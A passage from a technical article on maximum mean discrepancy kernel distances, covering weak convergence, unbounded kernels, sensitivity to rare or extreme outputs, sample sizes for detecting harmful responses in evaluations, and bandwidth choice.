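These kernels are unbounded. For q = 1, the squared MMD between a generator that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs R is R, which has no upper limit, so probability can't move off to infinity without the MMD detecting it. Rosenzweig and colleagues prove that if the distributions in a sequence become arbitrarily close to each other under such a distance, the sequence converges weakly to a probability distribution.

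The limit may still lie outside the class for which they define the distance. With q = 1, that class contains the distributions with a finite average of √|x|. Their example puts a weight proportional to 2^(−k/2)/k on the value 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Moving all the weight beyond the nth value to 0 gives a distribution with a finite average of √|x|, and these distributions get arbitrarily close to one another as n grows. In the limit, the average of √|x| is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The metric is therefore incomplete on the original class. Adding the missing limits, which are all real probability distributions, makes it complete. Some distributions with even heavier tails remain excluded.

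So no kernel gives a metric that covers all distributions on a non-compact space, tracks weak convergence and is complete. This limitation applies to distances based on Hilbert spaces. Other kinds of distance can avoid it, as McCarty's replacement for MMD does. Saldi and Yüksel point out that completeness is not a topological property, meaning that the same sequences can converge to the same limits under two metrics even if only one metric is complete. For example, the same sequences of real numbers converge to the same limits whether distance is |x − y| or |arctan x − arctan y|. But under the arctan metric, the numbers 1, 2, 3, … get arbitrarily close to one another without converging to any number, so that metric is not complete.

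The energy distance also barely separates generators A and B. For q = 1, the squared distance on the line is the area under the squared difference of the two cumulative distribution functions. These functions differ by 1/n on n intervals of length 10, so the squared distance is 10/n, or 0.001 for n = 10,000. An unbounded kernel prevents a sequence of distributions from drifting off to infinity, but the distance between two distributions that share no outputs can still be small.

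### When convergence in MMD is real convergence

Completeness matters for sequences whose limit nobody knows in advance. Evaluators often have a reference, such as a set of real photographs, and need a weaker property than completeness. If the MMD to the reference falls to zero, the generators' output distributions should converge weakly to the reference. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) calls this property weak convergence control and warns that being characteristic is not, by itself, a strong reason to use a kernel. The converse always holds for a bounded continuous kernel, because weak convergence to the reference then implies that the MMD falls to zero.

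Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, on a compact space, a bounded kernel's MMD tracks weak convergence in both directions if and only if the kernel is continuous and characteristic. Compactness matters because it guarantees that every sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges weakly to some distribution. If the sequence's MMD to the reference falls to zero, that limit has zero MMD to the reference, so with a characteristic kernel it is the reference. The same argument applies to every subsequence, so the whole sequence converges weakly to the reference. A similar argument shows that MMD is complete on a compact space. The Wasserstein distances also track weak convergence there, so, as *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (2025) notes, the same sequences converge under them and under MMD, even though the values can be very different.

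On a non-compact space the condition is stricter. For kernels whose functions vanish at infinity, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that MMD tracks weak convergence if and only if the kernel is continuous and integrally strictly positive definite.

The kernel that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues build from a function with a single zero is characteristic but fails this stricter condition. It has the form

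k(x, y) = g(x) κ(x, y) g(y)

where κ is bounded and integrally strictly positive definite, and g is zero at one point, positive everywhere else, and fades to zero far out. On the number line, take κ to be the Gaussian kernel and g(x) = |x|/(1 + x²), which is zero at x = 0. The resulting kernel gives the output 0 a similarity of zero to everything, including itself, so a reference that always outputs 0 has the zero function as its mean embedding. For a generator that always outputs x, the MMD to this reference is simply g(x):

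| Generator always outputs | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD to a reference that always outputs 0 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The further the generator moves from the reference, the smaller the distance becomes.

This kernel disproves a theorem in the 2018 version of *Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, by Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf. The theorem stated that on any locally compact space, which includes the number line, a bounded kernel tracks weak convergence exactly when it is continuous and characteristic. Simon-Gabriel, Schölkopf and two new co-authors corrected it in a 2020 preprint, which was published in a journal in 2023. The original proof took a subsequence of distributions along which the average of every function that vanishes at infinity converges, and wrongly assumed that the limit was a probability distribution. On a non-compact space the limit can have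 a total weight below 1, because such functions hardly respond to probability that is far out. The correction points out that Guilbart had already described kernels on the number line that contradict the theorem, in a side remark of a 1978 thesis.

The requirement that the functions vanish at infinity matters too. Adding the constant 1 to the kernel k above makes it integrally strictly positive definite but leaves the distances in the table unchanged. Conversely, for a Gaussian kernel g and a fixed point z, the kernel g(x, y) − g(x, z) − g(z, y) + g(z, z) has the same MMD as g, so it tracks weak convergence, but it is not integrally strictly positive definite because the mean embedding of a point mass at z is the zero function. When a kernel's functions don't vanish at infinity, one should therefore look for a kernel with the same MMD whose functions do, and check that one.

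The standard kernels (Gaussian, Laplace, Matérn and inverse multiquadric) do not have this problem. They are integrally strictly positive definite, and the functions in their reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces vanish at infinity. On Euclidean space, a sequence of distributions therefore converges weakly to a target distribution exactly when its MMD to the target goes to zero.

### Evaluating with and without a fixed reference

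With one of these standard kernels, the distance between a generator and a fixed reference can't shrink to zero while a fixed share of the generator's probability moves off to infinity. A test function can be close to 1 over a region containing nearly all of the reference's probability and fade to 0 outside it. Its average under the reference is nearly 1, but if a tenth of the generator's probability has moved far outside that region, its average under the generator is at most about 0.9. This difference does not shrink as that tenth moves further out, and the kernel's function space contains functions close to this one.

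Barp, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a general condition in *Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies*. If the function space contains suitable functions whose values far out exceed their average under the reference, then generators whose distance to the reference falls to zero must form a tight sequence. They also prove that, for a bounded continuous kernel that separates the reference from every other distribution, any tight sequence whose distance to the reference falls to zero converges to it. With such a kernel, the distance can therefore fall to zero without convergence only if probability mass escapes to infinity.

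The contrast between a fixed reference and a moving one shows up in a simple case. Suppose that a training run is going wrong, and that the outputs at each checkpoint follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation s that doubles from one checkpoint to the next. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the average similarity between draws from normal distributions with standard deviations a and b is 1/√(1 + a² + b²). This gives the MMD from each checkpoint to the next one, and to a standard normal reference:

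| Standard deviation s | MMD to the next checkpoint | MMD to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.671 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.751 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.759 |

The rows are snapshots at different scales and omit the checkpoints in between. A rule that stops training once successive checkpoints are close together would eventually stop this run and count it as converged, even though the distance to the reference rises towards 0.760, the norm of the reference's mean embedding.

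The same problem affects comparisons between two models. If both have drifted far from sensible outputs, their MMD can be close to zero even though their outputs have nothing in common, as with generators A and B. In monitoring, if one compares each month's answers with the previous month's instead of with a fixed baseline, the measured changes can get smaller and smaller while the model keeps moving away from where it started.

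Changing the bandwidth does not reliably solve this. The median heuristic sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of outputs. The bandwidth would therefore grow with s and keep the MMD between successive checkpoints roughly constant, so the run would no longer seem to converge. But each MMD value would come from a different kernel, so the values would not be comparable. For generators A and B with n = 10,000, the heuristic makes the problem worse. The median distance is about 58,600, and at that bandwidth the squared MMD is below 10⁻⁷, because a gap of 10 barely changes the kernel's value.

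A fixed reference doesn't guarantee a large distance either. When all of a generator's probability has escaped, its MMD to the reference is about the norm of the reference's mean embedding. That norm is 0.76 for the standard normal reference, but only 0.01 if the reference is generator A with n = 10,000. So when the reference is spread thinly compared with the bandwidth, a good generator and one whose probability has all escaped get nearly the same MMD.

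Some kernels give no protection against escaping probability, even when the reference is fixed. The best-known examples are the kernels behind kernel Stein discrepancies, which are MMDs used to check samples against a distribution whose density is known up to a constant. These kernels combine an ordinary kernel with the gradient of the reference's log density so that the reference's mean embedding is zero, which makes it possible to compute the distance without sampling from the reference. But the mean embedding of escaping probability also tends to approach zero, so the discrepancy can shrink even when the samples are not approaching the reference.

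Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, prove that in three or more dimensions, with a standard normal reference, a discrepancy built from a Gaussian or Matérn kernel can fall to zero along a sequence of samples that doesn't converge to any distribution. The same kernels work in one dimension.

A rough calculation shows why the dimension matters. For the standard normal reference, the new kernel gives a distant point x a similarity to itself of about ‖x‖². If n equally weighted points extend to a distance R, these self-similarities add about R²/n to the squared discrepancy. At a fixed spacing in d dimensions, R is proportional to n^(1/d), so the contribution is proportional to n^(2/d − 1), which goes to zero only when d is greater than 2. The similarities between different points must also vanish, which happens if the kernel decays quickly enough.

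Gorham and Mackey's remedy is a kernel that decays slowly. They show that the inverse multiquadric kernel, (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β, works for a wide class of references if β lies between −1 and 0, because the resulting function space contains functions that grow without limit as ‖x‖ increases. But Barp and colleagues show that for heavy-tailed references such as Student's t distribution, the standard construction fails with every bounded starting kernel.

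### Which outputs can escape?

Whether any of this applies depends on the space the kernel operates on, which is the embedding space if the outputs first pass through an encoder.

| Outputs | Kind of space | Can probability escape to infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| Images of a fixed size, with pixel values in a fixed range | compact | no |
| Sound clips of a fixed length, with bounded amplitude | compact | no |
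| Embeddings scaled to unit length | compact | no |
| Texts with a cap on their length | finite, so also compact | no |
| Embeddings without scaling | non-compact | yes |
| Texts of any length | non-compact | yes |

Unscaled embeddings are a borderline case. If the inputs are images of a fixed size and the encoder is a fixed, continuous function, all its possible embeddings lie in some compact set, because continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets. But that set may be very large compared with the bandwidth, and evaluators rarely know its size, so it is safer to treat the embeddings as unbounded. Scaling them to unit length prevents escape to infinity but also discards any difference that shows up only in their length.

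For texts of any length, the simplest kernel equals 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Its squared MMD is the sum of (p − q)² over all texts, where p and q are the probabilities that the two models assign to a text. This kernel is integrally strictly positive definite and the functions in its RKHS vanish at infinity, so its MMD goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly. The calculation for A and B also becomes exact, because two models that choose uniformly from lists of n texts with no texts in common have a squared MMD of 2/n. Kernels that also count similar texts as partial matches need to be checked separately for these two conditions.

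A cap on length makes the number of texts finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are still 10²⁵⁰ texts of exactly fifty tokens, so n can be enormous and 2/n close to zero. With a fixed continuous kernel on a finite or compact space, an infinite sequence can't drift away, but the distances between very different models can still be very small.

The same thing happens with images. Suppose 20,000 random black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel values 0 and 1, are split in half, and each of two generators chooses uniformly from its own half. Any two images differ in roughly half of their 784 pixels, so they are about 20 apart. With σ = 1, different images have almost no similarity, and the squared MMD is 0.0002, as it was for generators A and B on the number line. With σ = 20, any two different images have a similarity of about 0.61. This is true both within and across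 the halves, so that similarity cancels, and the squared MMD falls to 2(1 − 0.61)/10,000, or about 0.00008.

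## Can a bounded kernel miss rare and extreme outputs?

The length of a language model's responses has a long tail. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found heavy-tailed lengths even among responses to the same prompt. *SnowballCost* (2026) reports that in datasets of long-form writing and reasoning, about 1% of responses exceed 15,000 to 22,000 tokens and the longest reach 34,000 to 88,000, while some services allow 128,000 or more. A few very long responses can pull the average far from the typical length (*Robust Length Prediction*, 2026), but an MMD that applies a Gaussian kernel to the lengths hardly changes when those responses become ten times longer.

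The reason is that a bounded continuous kernel's function space contains only bounded continuous functions. Modeste and Dombry (2024), in *Characterization of translation invariant MMD on Rd and connections with Wasserstein distances*, conclude that convergence in such an MMD can't guarantee more than weak convergence. That leaves the mean uncontrolled, as an earlier example showed, and the variance and the tails as well:

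- A generator that outputs n or −n with probability 1/(2n) each, and 0 otherwise, converges weakly to one that always outputs 0. Its mean is correct, but its variance is n.
- A normal distribution mixed with a share 1/n of a Cauchy distribution converges weakly to the normal distribution. For every n, however, the mixture's tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

In both cases the MMD to the limit goes to zero.

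### How far can a small fraction move the distance?

Suppose that a fraction ε of a model's outputs changes and the rest stays the same. Write A for the distribution of the unchanged outputs, B for the changing ones before the change, and C for the same ones afterwards. Then

P = (1 − ε)A + εB and P′ = (1 − ε)A + εC

Subtracting cancels A and leaves P′ − P = ε(C − B). MMD is the norm of this difference's mean embedding, so

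MMD(P, P′) = ε · MMD(B, C)

For a non-negative kernel bounded by 1, the squared MMD between B and C is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. This gives the contamination bound:

MMD(P, P′) ≤ √2 · ε

The bound doesn't depend on how far the outputs moved. If the kernel can take values down to −1, the bound rises to 2ε. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2019) prove this form of the bound in *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation*.

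If 1% of responses become 10,000 tokens longer, the average length rises by 100 tokens, but the MMD between the old and new length distributions is at most 0.01 × 1.414, or about 0.014. If the same responses become 100,000 tokens longer, the average rises by 1,000 tokens and the bound on the MMD stays the same. By the triangle inequality, the MMD between the model's lengths and any third distribution, such as the lengths of human answers, also changes by no more than this bound.

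A wider bandwidth makes the kernel better at distinguishing extreme lengths but worse at distinguishing ordinary ones. With σ = 10,000 tokens, the kernel distinguishes an extra 10,000 tokens from an extra 100,000, but it gives responses of 200 and 600 tokens a similarity of 0.999. Capping the length helps in principle because it makes the space compact, so convergence in MMD then implies convergence of the mean. But under a cap of 128,000 tokens, changing one response in 1,280 can still add 100 tokens to the average while changing the MMD by at most 0.0011.

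The MMD can miss this kind of change even when a simple count detects it. In samples of 1,000 responses from before the change and 1,000 from after it, about ten of the later responses are extremely long. Suppose none of the earlier ones are. If the labels were assigned at random, all ten would land in the same sample only about 2 times in 1,000, so counting the extremely long responses reveals the change. Now suppose that ordinary lengths follow a normal distribution and that the kernel's bandwidth equals that distribution's standard deviation. The true squared MMD is then 0.00016, but chance alone gives the unbiased estimate a standard deviation of about 0.0008, so the permutation test will usually miss the change.

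### Why statisticians count this as a merit

Much of the statistical literature presents the same bound as an advantage, because there the unusual fraction ε consists of faulty records and the analyst wants to know about the rest. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier study models fitted to contaminated data by minimizing the MMD. If the clean distribution belongs to the family of models, the expected MMD between it and the model fitted to n independent observations is at most 4ε + 2/√n. For 10,000 observations of which 1% are faulty, this limit is 0.06, whatever values the faulty records contain. By contrast, a single faulty record can move an ordinary average by any amount.

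Their analysis of a normal distribution in d dimensions also shows which outliers distort the fitted centre most. Very distant outliers have practically no effect. The most harmful ones are about √d standard deviations from the centre, about as far as a typical clean observation, so they don't stand out.

Contamination still affects a robust MMD. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, stress that an MMD computed on a contaminated pool converges to the distance from the mixture, not from the clean distribution, however large the pool. They correct for this with a small, hand-checked subset. Their method needs no assumption about the contaminating distribution if the kernel is bounded, but an unbounded kernel requires conditions on that distribution's moments.

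*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) builds the tolerance into a permutation test. If the kernel is bounded by 1 and the smaller sample has n outputs, replacing one output changes the biased estimate of the MMD by at most √2/n. To allow for r corrupted outputs, Schrab and Kim raise the rejection threshold by 2r times that amount. With n = 1,000 and r = 10, the threshold rises by 0.028, twice the largest MMD that the 1% of long responses could produce. A test that tolerates ten corrupted outputs therefore also tolerates ten genuine runaway responses. Schrab and Kim state that a larger r makes the test more robust but less powerful. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the outliers are, and in generator evaluation they are usually outputs the model really produced.

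### Do unbounded kernels solve the problem?

The limit of √2 disappears if k(x, x), the similarity of an output to itself, can grow without limit. The energy kernels introduced earlier have this property, since k(x, x) = |x|^q with 0 < q < 2. With these kernels, moving a fraction ε of the outputs from 0 to R gives an MMD of ε · R^(q/2). For q = 1, ε = 0.01 and R = 10,000, the MMD is 1, compared with at most 0.014 for the Gaussian kernel. Polynomial kernels are far more sensitive to this change. With the cubic kernel (1 + xy)³, the MMD includes the difference in third moments, which here is 10¹⁰.

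An MMD that grows with R can still go to zero while the generators' means stay different. Suppose one generator outputs n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and another always outputs 0. For q = 1, the energy MMD between them is √n/n = 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, although their means are always 1 and 0.

Modeste and Dombry study how much the energy kernels control by comparing convergence in energy MMD with Wasserstein convergence of order β, which means weak convergence together with convergence of the average of |x|^β. If the energy MMD to a fixed distribution falls to zero, Wasserstein convergence holds for every order β below q/2. Since q is less than 2, these orders are all below 1, which is too low to guarantee that the mean converges. They also conjecture that the guarantee fails at β = q/2.

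Rosenzweig and colleagues confirmed the conjecture in 2026. In their example for q = 1, a generator outputs 2^k with probability proportional to n^(−3/4) · 2^(−k/2), for k from 1 to n, and otherwise outputs 0. The n nonzero values contribute equally to the average of √|x|, which grows like n^(1/4), while the MMD to a generator that always outputs 0 shrinks like n^(−1/4). Their example of the energy MMD's incompleteness, described earlier, assigns probabilities in a similar way.

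One way to control the mean is to add the dot-product kernel to a Gaussian kernel, which adds the squared difference between the two means to the squared MMD. But large positive and negative outputs can cancel in the mean, so the average absolute value can still go wrong, and Wasserstein convergence of order 1 requires that average to converge too. Modeste and Dombry prove that no translation-invariant MMD, meaning one that stays the same whenever both distributions shift by the same amount, can track Wasserstein convergence of order 1 or higher. Their solution gives up translation invariance and adds a term built from absolute values to the Gaussian kernel. On the number line, the simplest version is

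k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2) + |x| · |y|

The extra term adds the squared difference between the two average absolute values to the squared MMD, and the resulting distance does track order-1 Wasserstein convergence.

The table compares a standard normal distribution with a copy in which 1% of the probability has moved to the value R. The columns use different units, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

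| R | Change in mean | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Energy, q = 1 | Modified Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.0078 | 0.0072 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0126 | 0.100 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0126 | 1.000 | 100 |

Modeste and Dombry also compared kernels in simulations, testing samples of 100 points against a standard normal distribution in 1, 10 and 100 dimensions. In some tests they replaced a share of the points with draws from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. The Gaussian kernel had the lowest power in every dimension. Power increased with q among the energy kernels, and the modified Gaussian kernel had power close to that of the Wasserstein-1 distance. When all the points came from a t distribution in 10 or 100 dimensions, the energy kernels did no better than the Gaussian, and the modified Gaussian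 was the only MMD kernel that did noticeably better. A large q isn't always better. Modeste and Dombry cite earlier experiments in which a small exponent worked best for detecting a fine ripple on a normal distribution.

### What unbounded kernels cost

An unbounded kernel's MMD is undefined for some distributions. The mean embedding of P exists only if the average of √k(X, X) is finite, as Lerasle, Szabó and colleagues (2018) state in *MONK*. For a Gaussian kernel this average is always 1. The Cauchy distribution meets the condition for the energy kernel with q = 1, which requires a finite average of √|x|, but not for the cubic kernel, which requires finite third moments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that every unbounded kernel has this restriction, because its function space contains an unbounded function and one can always construct a distribution under which that function has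 no finite average.

An estimate from a finite sample exists even when the true distance doesn't, but it can be very unstable. Lerasle and colleagues warn that with unbounded kernels, including polynomial kernels and many kernels on strings, one outlier can ruin the usual estimate. In a sample of 1,000, moving one output from 0 to 10,000 can change the estimated MMD by up to 0.0014 with a Gaussian kernel, 0.1 with the energy kernel for q = 1, and about 10⁹ with the cubic kernel. Distance correlation, which measures dependence using the same kind of pairwise distances as the energy distance, has a related weakness. Leyder, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) prove in *Is Distance Correlation Robust?* that its breakdown value is zero, so an arbitrarily small share of badly placed data can spoil it.

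To limit the effect of corrupted outputs, Lerasle and colleagues divide the sample into blocks, average each test function within each block, and take the median across blocks. This works as long as the corrupted outputs affect fewer than half of the blocks. But the estimate can then miss rare, extreme outputs again. If 1,000 responses form 50 blocks, ten runaway responses can affect at most ten blocks, so they have little effect on the median.

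How much does the extra sensitivity gain once noise is taken into account? Rosenzweig and colleagues give an exact formula for the energy kernels. The expected squared MMD between N independent outputs and the distribution they came from is the average of |X − X′|^q divided by 2N. When a small fraction ε lies at a large distance R, this noise is about εR^q/N. The true squared MMD caused by the same fraction is ε²R^q. Dividing the second by the first gives

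signal / noise ≈ Nε

R cancels, leaving the expected number of extreme outputs in the sample. With N = 1,000, q = 1 and R = 10,000, the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.1 if 1 in 100 outputs is extreme. If only 1 in 1,000 is extreme, both are about 0.01.

A permutation test has the same limit. Shuffling is equally likely to put a single output in either sample, however extreme the output is, so that output can't by itself make the original labelling unusual. Modeste and Dombry's simulations didn't have this limit, because they compared each sample with a known distribution that they could sample as often as they liked.

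### Can any score verify the tails?

Forecasters have debated this question in terms of proper scoring rules, which score a forecast distribution so that the true distribution has the best expected score. Every squared MMD is the gap between a forecast's expected score and the best possible expected score under some proper scoring rule. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for weather forecasts, corresponds to the energy kernel with q = 1.

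Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, subject to integrability conditions, two distributions with different tails can have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule. This includes scoring rules based on unbounded kernels. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As λ shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value, but for every positive λ the heavier tail still dominates far enough out.

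*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes that using several scores may get around this problem, since a mixture that does well under one may do badly under another. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) gives a more basic reply, that the same argument would rule out using scores to check a variance, because an arbitrarily small change to a distribution can give it any variance. If nε is small for a sample of size n, the data almost certainly contain no trace of the difference, so no method can find it without further assumptions about how the tail behaves.

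### Outputs that never appear in the sample

If a model produces some output with probability p, the probability that n independent responses contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an output with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of 780 responses, this is 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or about 0.46. When this happens, no choice of kernel or metric can show that the model produces the output, because the sample contains no example of it.

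Finding no rare outputs in n independent samples still sets an upper limit of about 3/n on their rate p, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful responses. The public prompt sets it covers include StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, and AdvBench, with 520, and the largest it reviews has 2,100.

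| Responses, none of them harmful | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 780 | 0.38% | 46% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The bound applies only to the kind of prompts tested, and near-copies of one prompt don't count as independent trials. It is also only an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when no harmful responses are observed, the lower end of the standard exact interval is zero. Such a result is therefore consistent with any harm rate from zero up to the bound.

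One harmful response is not enough to show that a model has become worse. If two models were equally likely to give harmful responses, and equal-sized samples from them contained six in total, all six would come from the same model 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. A split of five to none would not be significant at the 5% level. If the old model never gives a harmful response and the new one gives them at a rate of 1 in 1,000, sampling 6,000 responses from each gives only a 55% chance of seeing six or more.

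Those figures apply when someone reads the responses or runs a classifier that recognizes the harmful ones. Detecting harmful responses with a bounded kernel applied to all the responses together takes far more data. Harmful responses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 change the MMD by at most 0.0014 and the squared MMD by at most 0.000002. In the earlier example with normally distributed lengths, each sample needs about half a million responses before the chance variation in the estimate shrinks to the size of such a change.

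## How many samples does a kernel test need to see a real difference?

The half-million figure follows from the rate at which chance variation in the estimate shrinks. When two samples of n outputs each come from the same distribution, the true squared MMD is zero, and the unbiased estimate varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

2√2 · √v / n

Here v is the variance of the centred kernel, which is k(x, y) minus x's average similarity to the whole distribution, minus the same average for y, plus the overall average similarity. The noise falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of an ordinary average, because the estimate averages roughly n² pairs whose centred values are uncorrelated. For a standard normal distribution and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, v is 0.073 and the standard deviation is 0.77/n.

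A permutation test at the 5% level rejects when the estimate exceeds roughly two of these standard deviations, so the true squared MMD has to be two to three standard deviations for the test to detect it reliably. The required n is therefore proportional to 1/MMD², and halving the MMD quadruples the required sample size. The multiples of the standard deviation are only a guide, because the estimate gets noisier when the distributions differ.

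### A fine ripple

Multiply the standard normal density by 1 + sin(ωx). The result is another probability density, with a ripple that doubles the original at its peaks and takes it to zero in its troughs. For any ω above about 2, the total variation distance between the two is about 0.32. The squared MMD is the double integral of the kernel against the ripple. Writing the product of two sines in terms of x − y and x + y, which are independent normal variables, gives

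MMD² = σ/(2√(σ² + 2)) · [exp(−ω²σ²/(σ² + 2)) − exp(−ω²)]

With σ = 1, this value is (exp(−ω²/3) − exp(−ω²))/(2√3), which is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ at ω = 6. The noise shrinks to that size at about 430,000 outputs per sample, and the test needs roughly 1.2 million for 80% power. The number of outputs per sample needed for the noise to match the true value rises from 550 at ω = 4 to about 5 billion at ω = 8, although the total variation distance is the same at all three frequencies.

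The data themselves contain plenty of evidence. The average of sin(6x) is 0 under the normal distribution and ½ under the rippled one, so anyone who thought to compute it would have about 80% power with 30 outputs per sample. The kernel is what makes the problem hard. At ω = 6 the peaks are about 1.05 apart, and a kernel with bandwidth 1 averages over peaks and troughs together. Changing the bandwidth changes the answer:

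| Bandwidth σ | True squared MMD at ω = 6 | Standard deviation of the noise | n at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.027/n | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0.0000018 | 0.77/n | 430,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.59/n | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.20/n | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.00035 | 0.063/n | 180 |

With σ = 0.1, fewer than 100 outputs per sample are enough for 80% power.

The earlier result of Sriperumbudur and colleagues, that different distributions can lie arbitrarily close in MMD, is a general version of this example. Their theorem assumes a compact space, a kernel with bounded eigenfunctions (the kernel's component functions, ordered roughly from smooth to rapidly oscillating), and component weights that fall off quickly enough. The proof adds a fixed amount of a single eigenfunction to a density. This changes the expected value of that eigenfunction by a fixed amount, yet the MMD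 goes to zero as the eigenfunction oscillates faster. That is a stronger result than the existence of close pairs, which also follows from mixing a tiny share of any other distribution into the first. The pair is chosen for a given kernel, so the theorem doesn't produce a pair that every kernel misses.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also estimated the squared MMD for ripples of half this strength, averaging over 100 repetitions with 1,000 samples each. With a Gaussian kernel, the average fell as the ripple's frequency rose. With a triangular kernel, which equals 1 − t at distance t and zero beyond distance 1, the average also dipped wherever the frequency matched a zero of the kernel's spectrum. The triangular kernel is still characteristic, but a finite sample may not reveal the difference near those frequencies.

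### Why a wide bandwidth compares mainly means

A wide Gaussian kernel loses more than fine ripples. When σ is large compared with the distances between outputs, the kernel is close to the first few terms of its series:

k(x, y) = 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − y‖⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

The constant 1 cancels in the squared MMD. For the next term, write a and b for the means of P and Q, and Σ_P and Σ_Q for their covariance matrices. The trace of a covariance matrix, tr, is the total variance over all coordinates. The average squared distances are then

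- 2 tr Σ_P between two draws from P,
- 2 tr Σ_Q between two draws from Q,
- ‖a − b‖² + tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q between a draw from P and a draw from Q.

The traces cancel too, which leaves

MMD² = ‖a − b‖²/σ² + terms of order 1/σ⁴

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski give this expansion, and also the next term for normal distributions with equal means:

MMD² ≈ [(tr Σ_P − tr Σ_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²]/(4σ⁴)

where the last norm sums the squared entries of the matrix. Expanding the fourth power directly shows that this term is the same for any two distributions with equal means and finite fourth moments, normal or otherwise.

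Beyond a certain bandwidth, doubling σ² halves both the noise and the contribution of a mean difference, but quarters the contribution of a covariance difference. Widening the kernel further therefore makes changes in covariance harder to detect, but not shifts of the mean. The median heuristic can already give a bandwidth in this range. Across fifteen pairs of symbolic music collections, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the squared MMD at the median bandwidth was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times ‖a − b‖²/σ². Comparing those collections by MMD at that bandwidth would therefore have revealed little beyond the distance between their means.

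### Why a very narrow bandwidth fails too

Consider a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings. Two draws have a squared distance of about 1,536, so the median heuristic sets σ² to about that. The squared norm of the mean embedding is

(σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2)

In 768 dimensions, the average kernel value between two independent samples from the same distribution is 0.61 at the median bandwidth, but only 0.00005 when σ² is 0.05 times the median squared distance. At the smaller bandwidth, a generator with the same spread as the reference has a squared MMD of only about 0.0001, even if its outputs lie nowhere near the reference.

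A permutation test can still work when the norm is tiny, because it depends on the ratio of the true squared MMD to the noise, and any factor common to both cancels. The table gives the number of outputs per sample at which the true squared MMD equals one standard deviation of the noise, for two changes to the distribution. The first moves the mean by 1, and the second increases the standard deviation of a quarter of the coordinates by 5%.

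| σ² as a multiple of the median squared distance | Squared norm of the mean embedding | n for the mean shift | n for the change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 78 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 78 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 88 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 640 | 190 |
| 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 120,000 | 30,000 |

The useful range has both a lower and an upper limit because squared distances in high dimension are nearly all alike. Here they vary by about 5% around 1,536. At the median bandwidth, a typical variation moves the kernel value only between 0.59 and 0.62. Over that short range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, and a linear kernel of this kind compares only means, as the expansion above showed. With the multiplier at 0.05, the same variation changes the kernel value by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so the kernel's curvature matters and it responds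 to spread. With the multiplier at 0.005, the factor is about 160. The averages then depend on the few pairs that are unusually close together, and those pairs differ from sample to sample.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski simulated the same change in spread in 768 dimensions. With 500 outputs per sample, the test detected it in 10% of runs when the kernel's bandwidth was the median squared distance, and in all runs when the bandwidth was 0.05 times that value. At the median, the detection rate rose to 46% with 2,000 outputs and 100% with 6,000. MMDAgg, a test that combines several kernels, detected the change in 95% of runs with 500 outputs. On real music and audio embeddings, however, a bandwidth of 0.01 times the median missed most of the mean shifts that wider bandwidths always detected.

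### How dimension affects power

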